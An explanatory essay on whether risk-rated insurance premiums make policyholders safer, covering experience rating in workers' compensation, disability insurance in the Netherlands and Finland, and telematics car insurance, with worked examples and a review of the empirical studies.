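# Whether risk-rated insurance premiums improve safety behavior

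## How a premium could change what the insured does

An insurer agrees to pay for a customer's losses in return for a premium, which the customer pays in advance, usually once a year. A risk-rated premium varies with the insurer's estimate of the customer's risk, so a factory with sprinklers pays less for fire cover than an otherwise similar factory without them. Insurers have a commercial reason to charge this way, because an insurer that charges everyone the same loses its safest customers to cheaper rivals. Many economists, lawyers and legislators also hope that customers will become safer in order to pay less. Employers, motorists, oil drillers, nuclear utilities and national governments have all bought cover on terms that might have had this effect, and some legal scholars now want a similar arrangement for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

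An older worry was that insurance would make people less careful. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to people it has harmed. According to the economist Steven Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), Europeans at the start of the nineteenth century would have thought it immoral to sell such insurance, and the Soviet Union banned it. The paper calculates that by 1990 insurers were making about 93.5% of all payments for civil wrongs in the United States. If insurers pay nearly everything that injured people collect, then how much the threat of a lawsuit deters a policyholder depends largely on the terms of the insurance contract.

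### What goes into a premium

An insurer bases a premium on the expected loss, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost. A firm with a 5% yearly chance of a $5 million accident has an expected loss of $250,000 a year. The insurer adds a loading for its expenses, its profit and the risk that its estimate is wrong. The policy also has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. The policyholder bears any loss above the limit, or the victims do if the policyholder cannot pay.

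When the insurer bears a loss, the policyholder has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. It can occur without any misconduct, as when a manager decides on financial grounds not to spend $60,000 preventing an accident that someone else will pay for.

Selection, the sorting of safer or riskier customers into a policy, is separate from a change in behavior but can look like one in the statistics. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to factories that accept a yearly inspection. Well-run factories sign up because they expect to pass, and badly run ones stay away. The inspected group then has fewer fires than the rest, but it would have had fewer even without the inspections. Any study of risk-rated premiums has to rule out selection before concluding that the premium changed behavior.

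### The incentive, in symbols

Let a precaution cost *c* a year, and let it lower the yearly probability of an accident from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The accident costs *L*. An uninsured firm that can pay its losses, and that cares only about its average costs, takes the precaution if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*.

Now give the firm full insurance, at a premium of π₀ without the precaution and π₁ with it. The firm takes the precaution if

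*c* < π₀ − π₁.

When insurance covers the whole loss, an accident costs the firm money only through its premium. The firm's financial incentive to prevent accidents therefore depends on how closely the premium follows its real risk.

Often it follows only partway. Where an insurer bases the premium on the customer's own past losses, which is known as experience rating, it has to decide how far to trust the record. A bad year may reflect carelessness or bad luck. Actuaries, the statisticians who set premiums, deal with this by giving the record a weight between 0 and 1 called credibility, usually written *Z*:

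premium = *Z* × own experience + (1 − *Z*) × class average.

This formula leaves out the loading. American workers' compensation insurers use a more elaborate version, called the experience modification. An employer with hundreds of small injuries a year can have a *Z* near 1, because luck averages out. A small firm with one conceivable disaster gets a *Z* near 0 and pays roughly what other firms in its class pay. Since one firm hardly moves the class average, a precaution lowers its premium by about *Z* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* on average, and only after its record has had time to change.

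A precaution that costs $60,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 5% to 3% is worth having, because it prevents $100,000 of expected loss a year.

| Position of the firm | Yearly value of the precaution to the firm | Does the firm spend the $60,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay the whole loss | $100,000 | Yes |
| Fully insured, flat premium | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, premium follows risk completely | $100,000 | Yes |
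| Fully insured, *Z* = 0.5 | $50,000 | No |

In the last row, the insurer's price list shows premiums that rise and fall with risk, but the discount for the precaution is $10,000 less than its cost, so the firm doesn't take the precaution. With half-strength rating, the firm still takes precautions that cost less than $50,000, but not the worthwhile ones that cost between $50,000 and $100,000.

Rare losses make the problem worse. A firm that skips the precaution has about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without an accident, and a firm that takes it has about a 74% chance, so an insurer learns very little from ten clean years about which kind of firm it has. (Pricing by class average has a different weakness. It works best when customers' losses are independent, and one cyberattack can hit thousands of customers in a day.) An insurer can avoid relying on the accident record by using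 practice-based rating, which sets the premium by observable evidence of precautions, such as an inspection score or driving data. The insurer can then give the discount immediately, but the discount will be the right size only if the insurer can verify the precaution and knows roughly how much it reduces the risk.

### When the insurer cannot see care

The standard remedy for moral hazard is to sell less than full cover, which can improve care even when the premium does not respond to anyone's behavior. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, survey the theory behind contracts that leave part of each loss with the policyholder, either as a deductible (the first slice of the loss) or as co-insurance (a share of it). In Shavell's example, a $1,000 precaution lowers the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%, and the insurer cannot tell who has taken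 it. Someone with full cover will not take it, so the fair premium is 10% of $100,000, or $10,000. Someone with only $60,000 of cover would have to pay the other $40,000 after an accident, so the precaution saves them an expected 3% of $40,000, or $1,200, and is worth buying. The insurer can then charge 7% of $60,000, or $4,200.

Deductibles have to be large to induce safety spending on their own. Under a flat premium, the firm in the table would spend the $60,000 only if it had to bear more than $3 million of its $5 million loss. If the insurer also rated it at *Z* = 0.5, a deductible of just over $1 million would be enough. Deductibles and risk rating therefore reinforce each other, which is good for safety but makes the effect of the price alone harder to measure.

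### Firms that cannot pay

The uninsured firm in the table could cover the whole loss. Many firms could not pay the full damages they may cause, which makes them "judgment-proof" in legal terms. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. If the firm in the example had only $2 million, the $60,000 precaution would be worth 2% of $2 million to it, or $40,000, so it would not take the precaution even without insurance.

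The firm will probably not buy insurance either. Full cover would cost $250,000 a year before loading, but the firm's own expected loss is only $100,000 because it cannot lose more than its assets. Three-fifths of the premium would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a party that dislikes risk buys no cover until its assets pass a critical level, and a party indifferent to risk never buys any. This reluctance to insure is the usual argument for making cover compulsory.

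Compulsory insurance can increase or reduce care, depending on whether the insurer can observe it. Shavell found that if the insurer can observe care and price it, compulsory full cover leads even the judgment-proof firm to take the right amount of care. In the example, the value of the precaution to the firm rises from $40,000 to $100,000. If the insurer cannot observe care, compulsory cover removes the firm's existing incentive. The value falls from $40,000 to nothing, and the firm would stop taking a $30,000 precaution that it used to take. Shavell's illustration is an electric utility worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of cover on a nuclear plant. Without the cover, the utility could lose its $200 million, so it may pay for extra inspections and operator training. With the cover, it may not do so if the insurer cannot judge the training. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory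 Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also concludes that the effect depends on whether insurers can observe care. The strongest version of the result, in which care falls to zero, assumes a single period. Insurers who raise premiums after a claim restore some of the incentive.

A nearly insolvent firm could, in theory, even take too much care, because part of the money it spends on prevention would otherwise have gone to its victims, so the firm doesn't bear the full cost (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, drawing on the economist Randolph Beard). This effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it is little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

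### Less driving, fewer claims

A premium can reduce accidents without making anybody more careful. Crashes depend on how attentively people drive and how far, and oil spills depend partly on how much oil is shipped. Economists call attentiveness the level of care and the amount of driving or shipping the level of activity. Shavell thinks insurers can usually observe activity more easily than care because they can count miles or gallons. If a shipper must carry full cover and the premium rises with each gallon, the shipper pays for the expected harm of shipping and will ship less, whether or not its crews become more careful. He also mentions parents who delay letting a teenager drive because of the extra premium. In such cases, accidents per person fall while accidents per mile may not change, so a study that measures only one of these rates can mislead.

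A fall in claims is even weaker evidence. Insurers' records consist of claims, and under experience rating each claim raises the policyholder's later premiums. A firm can avoid that increase by preventing the accident, but it can also pay small losses itself, discourage an injured worker from filing, or contest the claim. All of these lower the insurer's loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums earned), but only prevention reduces injuries. Counts that do not depend on the insurer, such as hospital admissions or a regulator's log of spills, are therefore stronger evidence.

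### Compared with what?

People who disagree about insurance and safety are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether customers who have cover anyway take more care under rated premiums than under flat ones. In the table, the incentive to take care is $100,000 under a rated premium and nothing under a flat one, the largest possible difference. Others are asking whether insured firms take more care than uninsured ones. Even a perfect premium only restores the $100,000 incentive a solvent firm had without insurance. A study can therefore find that rating works very well without giving any reason to think that insurance makes solvent firms safer.

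Government regulation is an alternative to insurance. A safety rule can force a firm to install a device even if the firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. But the regulator has to know which device to require, and, as Shavell points out, a firm that obeys the rules pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it still has too much reason to carry on the activity. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) describes another advantage of premiums. A regulator must either require a precaution of everyone or not require it. An insurer can charge less to firms that take the precaution, so those that can install it cheaply will do so while the others pay the higher premium.

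The same two scholars make two claims that are easy to confuse. In the condensed version of their article published by the Cato Institute, they write that workers' compensation reduces injuries more effectively than fault-based lawsuits or direct regulation, and that experience rating has improved workplace safety, especially at larger firms. Only the second claim is about how insurance is priced. The first is about a whole legal regime, which requires employers to pay compensation regardless of fault and to buy insurance, and which could succeed even if premiums were flat.

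### What else an insurer can do

Pricing is one of several ways insurers can influence what the insured does. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* sorts insurers' activities into seven categories: risk-based pricing, underwriting (deciding whom to cover and on what terms), contract design, claims management, loss prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators.

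- **Deductibles and limits** leave part of the loss with the policyholder.
- **Conditions** make payment depend on stated precautions. Shavell notes that an insurer who can check care only after an accident can refuse to pay careless policyholders, and that this gives much the same incentive as a rated premium.
- **Inspection and advice** supply knowledge that the customer may lack. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built, according to the Cato Institute article, and workers' compensation insurers coach employers on the layout of the workplace.
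- **Refusal** keeps the worst risks out. Where the law or a lender demands cover, a firm that no insurer will accept may have to close.
- **Rescission** cancels a policy after a loss if the customer lied on the application. The insurer then has to investigate only the customers who claim, which is far cheaper than checking everybody in advance.
- **Safety research** spreads over a whole market. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, and insurers wrote many of the standards that became fire codes.

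Most of these would work under a flat premium. When accidents fall after an insurer introduces a questionnaire, an engineer, a deductible and a discount, the discount may have contributed very little. But sometimes the price has an effect that nothing else would. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so owners acting alone buy too few. Insurers cover many of those other cars, and often take 20% off the premium for a car that has one.

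### The dispute over "regulation by insurance"

Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude from examples like these that private insurers can and sometimes do regulate conduct better than the state. They argue that insurers have better information and that competition gives them a reason to use it. Government agencies inspect a small sample of what they regulate and earn nothing for doing it well, and courts see only what litigants bring them. An insurer collects data as part of its business. If it finds a cheap precaution, it can require customers to take it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs them, and win business from its rivals. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for any covered loss the customer prevents.

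Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, named this view the "regulation thesis" and attacked it in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Their central objection is that insurance creates moral hazard, which deductibles, inspections and rated premiums mostly serve to reduce. An insurer that does this well has limited the damage caused by its own product, and Abraham and Schwarcz do not think that counts as regulation. Trout summarizes the failures that critics have documented. Some insurers did not control moral hazard, did not coordinate with each other, underpriced risk to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to escape liability. The underpricing is especially damaging to Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument, which relied on competition to keep insurers attentive. *The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further, arguing that insurers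 as a group profit when risks persist, because people only buy cover against things they fear. It also argues that cyber insurers who pay ransoms finance further attacks.

Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI risks (it did not fund the article), tries to restate the dispute as a question that can be answered. He defines a *net regulatory effect* as a reduction in harm, after subtracting the effect of moral hazard, compared with markets, liability and self-interest operating without insurance. He says no one disputes that this effect sometimes occurs, and that the disagreement is about how often, how strongly and under what conditions.

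Trout's condition follows from the table above. If firms are solvent, well informed and rational, and courts work, firms already take every worthwhile precaution, so an insurer cannot improve on what they do. A net regulatory effect is possible only where something distorts a firm's incentives. The standard example is judgment-proofness. Trout adds races for market share, safety research that also benefits competitors, expected government bailouts, and overconfidence. He sees less room for insurers to help where the likely victims are a firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, and most room in rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, such as a reactor meltdown or a major oil spill.

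Trout relies mostly on theory and does not try to quantify these effects, so his framework helps identify where premiums might change behavior but gives little indication of how much. In his framework, the potential is greatest for the accidents with the least data. For those accidents, a firm's own loss history has a *Z* close to zero. An insurer that wants to reward care must therefore base premiums on the firm's practices, and must estimate how much each practice reduces the likelihood of an event that has rarely or never happened.

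## Workers' compensation: premiums that follow a firm's injury record

American workers' compensation insurance pays the medical bills of people injured at work and compensates them for lost wages, regardless of fault. Experience rating, which adjusts premiums for an employer's past losses, applies to every employer above a modest size. Injuries are common enough for an insurer to learn something from one employer's record, so if experience rating reduces injuries anywhere, it ought to do so here, at least for larger firms. Economists have looked for this effect since the 1980s.

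### How the modification works

In most states, the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) calculates an experience modification, or "mod", for each employer whose premium passes a threshold. (California and several other states run their own plans.) According to NCCI's 2021 guide, *ABCs of Experience Rating*, the insurer first multiplies the employer's payroll for each kind of work by a set rate. In one example, the rate is $63.17 per $100 of payroll for roofers and $0.75 for clerks, and a small roofing company owes $126,865 before the mod. The insurer then multiplies that amount by the mod, which is 1.00 for an employer with an average record. A mod of 1.25 raises the roofing company's bill to $158,581.

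The mod is based on three years of losses and skips the most recent year. A mod that takes effect on January 1, 2021, uses the policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019, because insurers have not yet valued the claims from 2020. An injury in 2019 therefore raises the premium in 2021, 2022 and 2023. A firm that makes its workplace safer in 2019 gets its first discount in 2021 and the full discount in 2023.

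NCCI compares these losses with the employer's expected losses, meaning what an average firm with the same payroll in the same kinds of work would have. It counts some dollars of loss more than others. It caps very large claims at a state limit ($250,000 in the guide's example), then splits each claim at a fixed point, $18,000 in most states, into a primary loss below that point and an excess loss above it. Ten injuries of $5,000 each produce $50,000 of primary losses, while one injury of $50,000 produces only $18,000.

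NCCI gives primary losses more weight because the number of injuries at a firm predicts its future costs better than the cost of any one injury. A fatal accident, for example, costs the insurer far more if the worker was young and had children, whatever precautions the employer took.

The formula is

mod = [*A*ₚ + *W* × *A*ₑ + (1 − *W*) × *E*ₑ + *B*] ÷ (*E* + *B*).

*A*ₚ and *A*ₑ are the employer's actual primary and excess losses, *E*ₑ is its expected excess losses, and *E* is its total expected losses. The formula counts actual primary losses in full. It gives actual excess losses a credibility weight, *W*, and gives the remaining weight, 1 − *W*, to expected excess losses, which are based on the class average. The ballast, *B*, is added to both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the mod toward 1.00 and keeps a single claim from moving it too far. Both *W* and *B* rise with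 expected losses, but *B* rises more slowly than *E*, so the ballast has less effect on large employers' mods. North Carolina's rating bureau, the NCRB, takes *W* and *B* from tables and also caps the mod.

NCCI's sample employer shows how much more weight the formula gives to primary losses than to excess losses. The employer has expected losses of $176,190, a *W* of 0.14 and ballast of $47,400. Its excess losses were about $88,000 below expectation, and its primary losses were about $12,400 above. Multiplying the $88,000 by *W* reduces it to about $12,300, which almost exactly offsets the higher primary losses, so the mod is 1.00.

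The split point stood at $5,000 for two decades, while inflation pushed more of each claim into the excess part. Actuaries concluded that the mod had come to give too little credit for good records and too little penalty for bad ones, according to Insurance Journal's *New Workers' Compensation Formula Lowers Premiums for Most Employers* (2013). NCCI raised the split point to $10,000 in 2013 and to $13,500 in 2014.

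### The same injury at a small and a large employer

Suppose an employee suffers a $50,000 injury at each of two firms. The small firm has expected losses of $15,000 over three years, a *W* of 0.05 and a ballast of $21,000. The large firm has expected losses of $1.5 million, a *W* of 0.45 and a ballast of $180,000. (These weights and ballasts are illustrative, not taken from any state's tables.)

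At the small firm, the injury adds 18,000 + 0.05 × 32,000 = $19,600 to the top of the fraction. The bottom is $36,000, so the mod rises by 0.54. At the large firm, the injury adds 18,000 + 0.45 × 32,000 = $32,400, but the bottom is $1.68 million, so the mod rises by only 0.02. The large firm still pays more for the injury because the increase applies to a premium a hundred times bigger. If each firm's premium before the mod equals its expected losses, the extra premium over three years is as follows.

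| Cost of the injury | Extra premium, small firm | Extra premium, large firm |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000, with lost wages | $2,100 (42% of the cost) | $4,500 (89%) |
| $50,000 | $8,200 (16%) | $28,900 (58%) |
| $500,000, counted as $250,000 | $12,300 (2.5%) | $109,300 (22%) |

Actual premiums are higher than this because they include a loading. NCCI's example employer owes $82,425 before the mod for a year with expected losses of $46,195 under the plan. At that ratio of premium to expected losses, the large firm would pay slightly more than the full cost of the $50,000 injury, and the small firm would pay about 29% of it.

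The share of an injury's cost that an employer pays back through higher premiums rises with the size of the firm and falls with the size of the injury. A $500,000 injury costs the small firm only 50% more than a $50,000 one. This makes sense for predicting next year's losses, but it makes the safety incentive uneven, because employers pay the smallest share of the cost of the most harmful injuries.

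### What happens to claims

A Toronto research group has twice graded the evidence on whether experience rating reduces injuries. Tompa and colleagues' *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found moderate evidence that a higher degree of experience rating reduces injuries. Tompa, Cullen and McLeod's *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (2012) found moderate evidence from six studies linking the introduction of rating to fewer injuries. It also found moderate evidence from seven studies that stronger rating is associated with fewer and less severe injuries. These grades depend on the number, quality and consistency of the studies. They measure how far to trust the direction of the effect, so a small effect can receive a high grade.

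Most of the early studies could not observe each firm's premium, so they used crude proxies. Ruser's *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (1985) used firm size, because larger firms' premiums depend more on their own injury records. When a state raises its benefits, the cost of each injury therefore rises more for large firms, so injuries should rise less at large firms than at small ones. Data from 25 manufacturing industries for 1972–1979 supported this prediction for injuries as a whole, but less clearly for injuries that led to lost workdays. Large firms also differ from small ones in many other ways, some of which could affect how injuries respond to benefits.

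In 2004, Ontario substantially increased the degree of experience rating for all firms. In *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 and tracked seven measures: the rates of all claims, lost-time claims, claims without lost time, permanent impairments, musculoskeletal disorders and acute injuries, and the number of days on benefit. All seven fell after the change, but they had already been falling before it, and because the reform covered every firm, there was no unaffected group for comparison. In some periods, rating was associated with certain kinds of claim and not others, which led the researchers to suspect that firms were managing claims and costs.

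*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared 5,309 Californian employers that had just received their first experience modification (mod) with 2,644 slightly smaller ones that had none. In the first year, claims per dollar of payroll fell 17% more among the newly rated employers, and lost-time claims fell 36% more. The Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau of California, an insurers' organization that issues the state's mods, published the study. California law requires the rating plan to encourage loss prevention, so the bureau was in effect checking whether its own product meets that requirement.

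Neither difference is statistically significant at the 95% level, mainly because most employers of this size have no claims. The report's summary and the WCIRB's announcement (2023) both give the 17% without that qualification. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Over the four years studied, 56% of the newly rated firms had no claims, compared with 72% of the unrated ones. Eligibility depends on payroll, so many of the newly rated firms had probably just grown. A growing firm's injury rate can change for reasons unrelated to its premium.

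In its other, stronger comparison, the bureau compared 14,757 employers whose mod rose from below average to above average, typically by 34 percentage points, with about 226,000 rated employers that had no such rise. A mod rises because of a bad year, and an ordinary year usually follows a bad one, so claims could fall after the rise even if safety didn't improve. Claims at these employers had already dropped from 200 to 121 per $100 million of payroll before the new mod took effect.

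Zhang and colleagues therefore measured only what happened afterward. Claim frequency fell 3% more than in the comparison group in the first year and 8% more by the third, both significant differences. A hazard that fades slowly, such as a dangerous contract that runs for a few years, could still explain part of these differences.

Over three years, medium-sized employers reduced claims by an average of 8% more than their comparison group, large ones by 5% and small ones by 2%. The weak response of small firms is consistent with the formula. The bureau suggests that large firms respond less than medium-sized ones because many already have policies with large deductibles, so they bear their own losses whatever their mod. Construction firms responded most, with a difference of 15% by the third year, but some construction projects are open only to bidders below a certain mod, and a mod of 125%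 can bring a state safety inspection. Losing a contract may cost a builder far more than the higher premium, so the 15% cannot be attributed to premiums alone.

### Evidence from disability insurance

Researchers have had better natural experiments in the Netherlands and Finland. Both countries charge employers for benefits paid to former employees with any disability, not only workplace injuries. An employer can reduce these charges by preventing illness and accidents or by helping a sick employee back to work.

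In 1998 the Netherlands began basing each firm's disability insurance premium on the benefits its former employees had drawn over five years. In 2003 and 2004 it put small firms back on flat rates for their sector, while large firms kept individual rates. *Assessing the effects of disability insurance experience rating* (de Groot and Koning, 2016) compared the two groups before and after this change, using records from 1999 to 2011 that covered more than 250,000 firms and almost ten million workers. Without individual rates, about 7% more employees of small firms went onto disability benefits, and 12% fewer left them.

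The effect was largely confined to the first year on benefit. The government restored rating for small firms in 2008, but de Groot and Koning found no effect from this change. By then, a reform had made employers responsible for two years of sick pay instead of one, so they were already paying directly for the period in which the premium had previously changed their behavior. An otherwise effective premium can add nothing if the employer already bears the cost in another way.

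Employers also have to notice the premium for it to change their behavior. In *Experience rating and the inflow into disability insurance* (2009), Koning found that Dutch firms cut their inflow into disability benefits by 15% after a premium increase. He attributed this to employers who had not known about the rating system until they got the bill. His data cover only firms already subject to rating, so this figure is less reliable than the 7%.

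The Finnish results are weaker. Firms with payrolls below €1.5 million pay a flat rate, firms above €24 million pay a fully rated premium, and the degree of rating rises linearly in between. A large firm can earn a 90% discount or pay a 450% surcharge. If rating changed employers' behavior, the relationship between firm size and disability should bend at the two thresholds. Kyyrä and Paukkeri (2018), in *Using a Kinked Policy Rule to Estimate the Effect of Experience Rating*, found no effect among workers as a whole, but full rating roughly halved the chance of a full disability pension for men under 50. The published version, *Does experience rating reduce sickness and disability claims?*, concludes that there was little or no effect.

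Finland's older scheme seems to have worked better. Until 2005, large employers paid a lump sum as soon as a former employee received a disability benefit. Korkeamäki and Kyyrä found in an earlier study that a larger employer share of this cost reduced both sick leave and the move from sick leave to disability. Kyyrä and Paukkeri point out that employers paid the lump sum immediately and for an identifiable person, whereas under the newer system the employer sees only a rate that reflects claims from two and three years earlier. The average cost to employers was meant to be about the same under both systems. American mods have a similar delay and a more complicated formula.

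A later study did find an effect under the newer system. A 2007 reform extended rated premiums to manual workers in construction, forestry, farming and dock work. Preliminary research was inconclusive, partly because too little time had passed. With longer data, *The Effects of Employers' Disability and Unemployment Insurance Costs on Benefit Inflows* (Kyyrä and Tuomala, 2022) found that rating reduced entry into sickness and disability benefits and increased participation in vocational rehabilitation. This may differ from the null result because employers have more influence over disability in heavy manual work than in the average job, though neither study tests that directly. The Upjohn Institute's *Safety at Work* project uses a comparable design to study workplace injuries in the United States and France, comparing firms on either side of size thresholds.

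### Fewer injuries or fewer claims?

Nearly all the studies above count claims or benefits, and the formula gives a firm the same premium whether an injury is prevented or no claim is filed for it. Suppose an employee of the large firm above has a $5,000 injury with lost wages. At the specimen employer's ratio of premium to losses, the claim would cost the firm about $8,000 over three years. If the firm instead paid the employee $5,000 and did not report the injury, it would save about $3,000.

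Neuhauser (2012), a Berkeley researcher, calculated that a single $3,700 claim would cost a small employer at the rating threshold $12,000 in extra premium over three years, which gives the employer a strong reason to pay the claim itself. NCCI tries to weaken this incentive by counting only 30% of any claim that involves medical treatment but no lost wages. But the discount also gives employers another reason to keep an injured person at work in some capacity, because the claim then stays in the discounted category.

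Advocates for injured workers say that employers respond in this way. Injured Workers Online's *Claims suppression & other harms* describes Ontario firms that tell injured employees to take sick days, or promise the whole crew a bonus if nobody reports an accident. A *Toronto Star* investigation found employers that had reported injuries as involving no lost time even when the worker was in hospital. Other employers fight legitimate claims on appeal, or dismiss the injured person for a supposedly unrelated reason, which can end both the benefits and the cost to the employer. Some hire temporary agency workers for the riskiest jobs, which keeps injuries off their own record but leaves the jobs as dangerous as before, and possibly more dangerous if the agency workers have less experience. As a result, a firm that honestly reports one accident can pay more than a competitor that hides several.

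The effect of early return to work is harder to judge. Kyyrä and Paukkeri cite Krueger's study of Minnesota, which found that injured employees came back sooner when their employer bore the full cost of claims. NCCI presents faster return as a benefit of rating. Early return may help an employee who gets suitable work and retraining, but harm one who has to come back before healing. In either case the injury has already happened, so a fall in benefit days is not evidence that rating prevents injuries.

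Deaths are the clearest way to distinguish injury prevention from claim suppression, because an employer can hardly hide one. Ontario introduced experience rating in forestry and construction in 1984, and Kyyrä and Paukkeri report that Bruce and Atkins found a significant fall in both industries' fatality rates afterward. This is the best evidence that rating by past losses can prevent injuries, but it covers only one province and two unusually dangerous industries with plenty of room for improvement.

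If employers mostly hide claims, minor claims should fall more than serious ones, because a sprained wrist is easier to conceal than a crushed hand. In California, however, lost-time claims had fallen 11% more than in the comparison group by the third year after a mod increase, while all claims had fallen 8% more. The bureau takes this to mean that employers prevented serious injuries. But putting injured people on light duty would produce the same figures, because it turns a lost-time claim into a medical one. Ruser's result was clearer for all injuries than for those that caused lost workdays, which is closer to what suppression would produce.

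Hospital records would test for claim suppression more directly, since a rise in treated work injuries without a matching claim would indicate it. The Ontario panel and the Californian, Dutch and Finnish studies used claims and benefit records instead. The Dutch system gives employers relatively little opportunity to suppress claims, because a disability claim follows automatically when the sick-pay period ends and a public agency assesses it. The 7% is therefore probably a real change in how many people ended up on benefits. Some of that change presumably came from getting sick employees back to work sooner, so it does not measure accidents prevented.

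Experts disagree about how much of the overall effect is a real improvement in safety. Kyyrä and Paukkeri read the workers' compensation literature as showing mostly real improvements, although they cite work by Thomason and Pozzebon on firms that dispute claims instead of investing in prevention. Neuhauser estimates that extending rating to more small employers would cut their injuries and costs by 8% to 16%, and attributes this to improved safety rather than reduced reporting. The Ontario team suspected that firms were managing claims. In *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems*, Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues (2012) complain that many statistical studies draw substantial conclusions from proxy measures, and that few qualitative studies look directly at experience rating.

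Given the fall in deaths in Ontario, Injured Workers Online goes too far in claiming that there is no direct evidence of prevention. But that fall does not show that the 8% drop in Californian claims reflects an equal drop in injuries. Fewer injuries could account for anywhere from nearly all of the drop in claims to rather little of it.

### Inspections and fines

In their 2007 review, Tompa and colleagues also graded the evidence on government enforcement of safety rules, the main alternative to pricing. They found strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries at the firms that receive them, compared with moderate evidence for experience rating. There was only limited to mixed evidence that inspections themselves reduce injuries or that penalties make other firms more careful. On these grades, raising premiums after claims has more research behind it than inspecting firms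 but rarely fining them, and less than fining the firms that are caught. The grades measure confidence that an effect exists, not its size, so they don't show whether a typical fine prevents more injuries than a typical premium increase.

Fines penalize the hazard itself, such as an unguarded saw, which may help explain why the evidence for them is stronger. A firm cannot avoid a fine by persuading an injured employee not to file a claim, and the fine arrives without the two-year delay of a premium increase. Practice-based rating could give an insurer some of the same advantage if it could afford to inspect firms often enough.

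## Car insurance that tracks driving

Car insurers can record how a customer drives on every trip, using a small device plugged into the car or a phone app, and adjust later premiums accordingly. This is called telematics or usage-based insurance. It is practice-based rating on a very large scale, with much more frequent monitoring than a factory gets from a safety inspector who might visit once a year. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 industry figure of nearly one in five American drivers enrolled.

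### From hard braking to a discount

Most programs record some mix of speed, braking, acceleration, mileage and time of day. Phone apps can also detect when the driver is handling the phone. In the app that Ebert and colleagues used, a hard brake means slowing by about 6.6 miles per hour in one second, and speeding means driving at least 10 miles per hour over the limit.

Insurers look for habits that predict crashes. Reimers and Shiller (2018) report in *Proprietary Data, Competition, and Consumer Effort* that Progressive, a large American insurer, found a 73% higher accident risk among drivers who braked hard more than eight times in 500 miles. Insurers combine such counts into a score, usually after three to six months, and use it to set a discount or, at some insurers, a surcharge on the driver's later policies.

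The older method is to charge drivers more after a crash. Many countries use a bonus-malus scale, on which each year without a claim moves the driver to a cheaper class and each claim moves the driver to a more expensive one. American insurers add surcharges, which ranged from 10% to 50% at the company studied in *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021). This method is called experience rating, and its weakness is that claims are rare. The average customer in that study filed a liability claim (for harm to other people or their property) about once in ten years. Drivers in Ebert and colleagues' trial braked hard 8.6 times per 100 miles, so an insurer tracking one of them for 1,000 miles would typically record 86 hard brakes and no claims.

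A surcharge after a claim is also a weak incentive because claims are rare. The average customer in Jin and Vasserman's study paid $632 every six months and had a 5% chance of a liability claim in that time. Becoming 30% safer would lower that chance to 3.5%. Even with a 50% surcharge, or $316, this would save the customer less than $5 on average on each later bill the surcharge would apply to. A 7% discount for a good driving score would save $44 per bill.

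### Safer drivers or safer driving?

Drivers who agree to monitoring have fewer crashes than drivers who refuse. This could be because safer drivers are more likely to agree, because monitoring makes people drive more safely, or both. Jin and Vasserman separated the two effects using records of more than a million customers of a large American insurer, in 22 states, from 2012 to 2016. They kept only policies with one driver and one car, so that they knew who was driving.

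The insurer offered monitoring once, to new customers. It told them that high mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking would count against them, but not how it calculated the discount. Those who joined got an average of 4.6% off their first six months, regardless of how they drove. They drove with the device for about 100 to 150 days. The device could beep at bad driving habits, and the insurer posted the results online. From the first renewal onward, each driver's premium depended on their monitoring score, and the average discount was about 7%. The insurer kept applying this discount after the monitoring ended.

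Because monitoring was temporary, Jin and Vasserman could compare the same people with and without the device. A careful person who joins is careful in both periods, so a rise in claims after the device comes out suggests a change in driving. To remove trends that affected everyone, they subtracted the change among customers who had not been through the program:

effect of monitoring = (claims after − claims during, for monitored drivers) − (the same difference, for unmonitored drivers).

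Monitoring reduced liability claims by about nine per 1,000 drivers, or 23%, during the monitored six months. The device was in the car for an average of 142 days, and scaling the reduction up to a full six months gives the paper's headline figure of 30%.

In that first half-year, monitored drivers had about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. The change in driving explains nine of the 14 (64%), and the other five are due to safer drivers being more likely to choose monitoring. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore overstate the effect on driving by more than half.

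The improvement ended when the monitoring did. Claims rose at the first renewal, and after that the gap between the two groups stayed about the same. Jin and Vasserman looked for signs that drivers had learned safer habits and found none. But the scores from the monitoring period still predicted later claims. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of drivers had 60% fewer claims than customers who had declined monitoring, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more.

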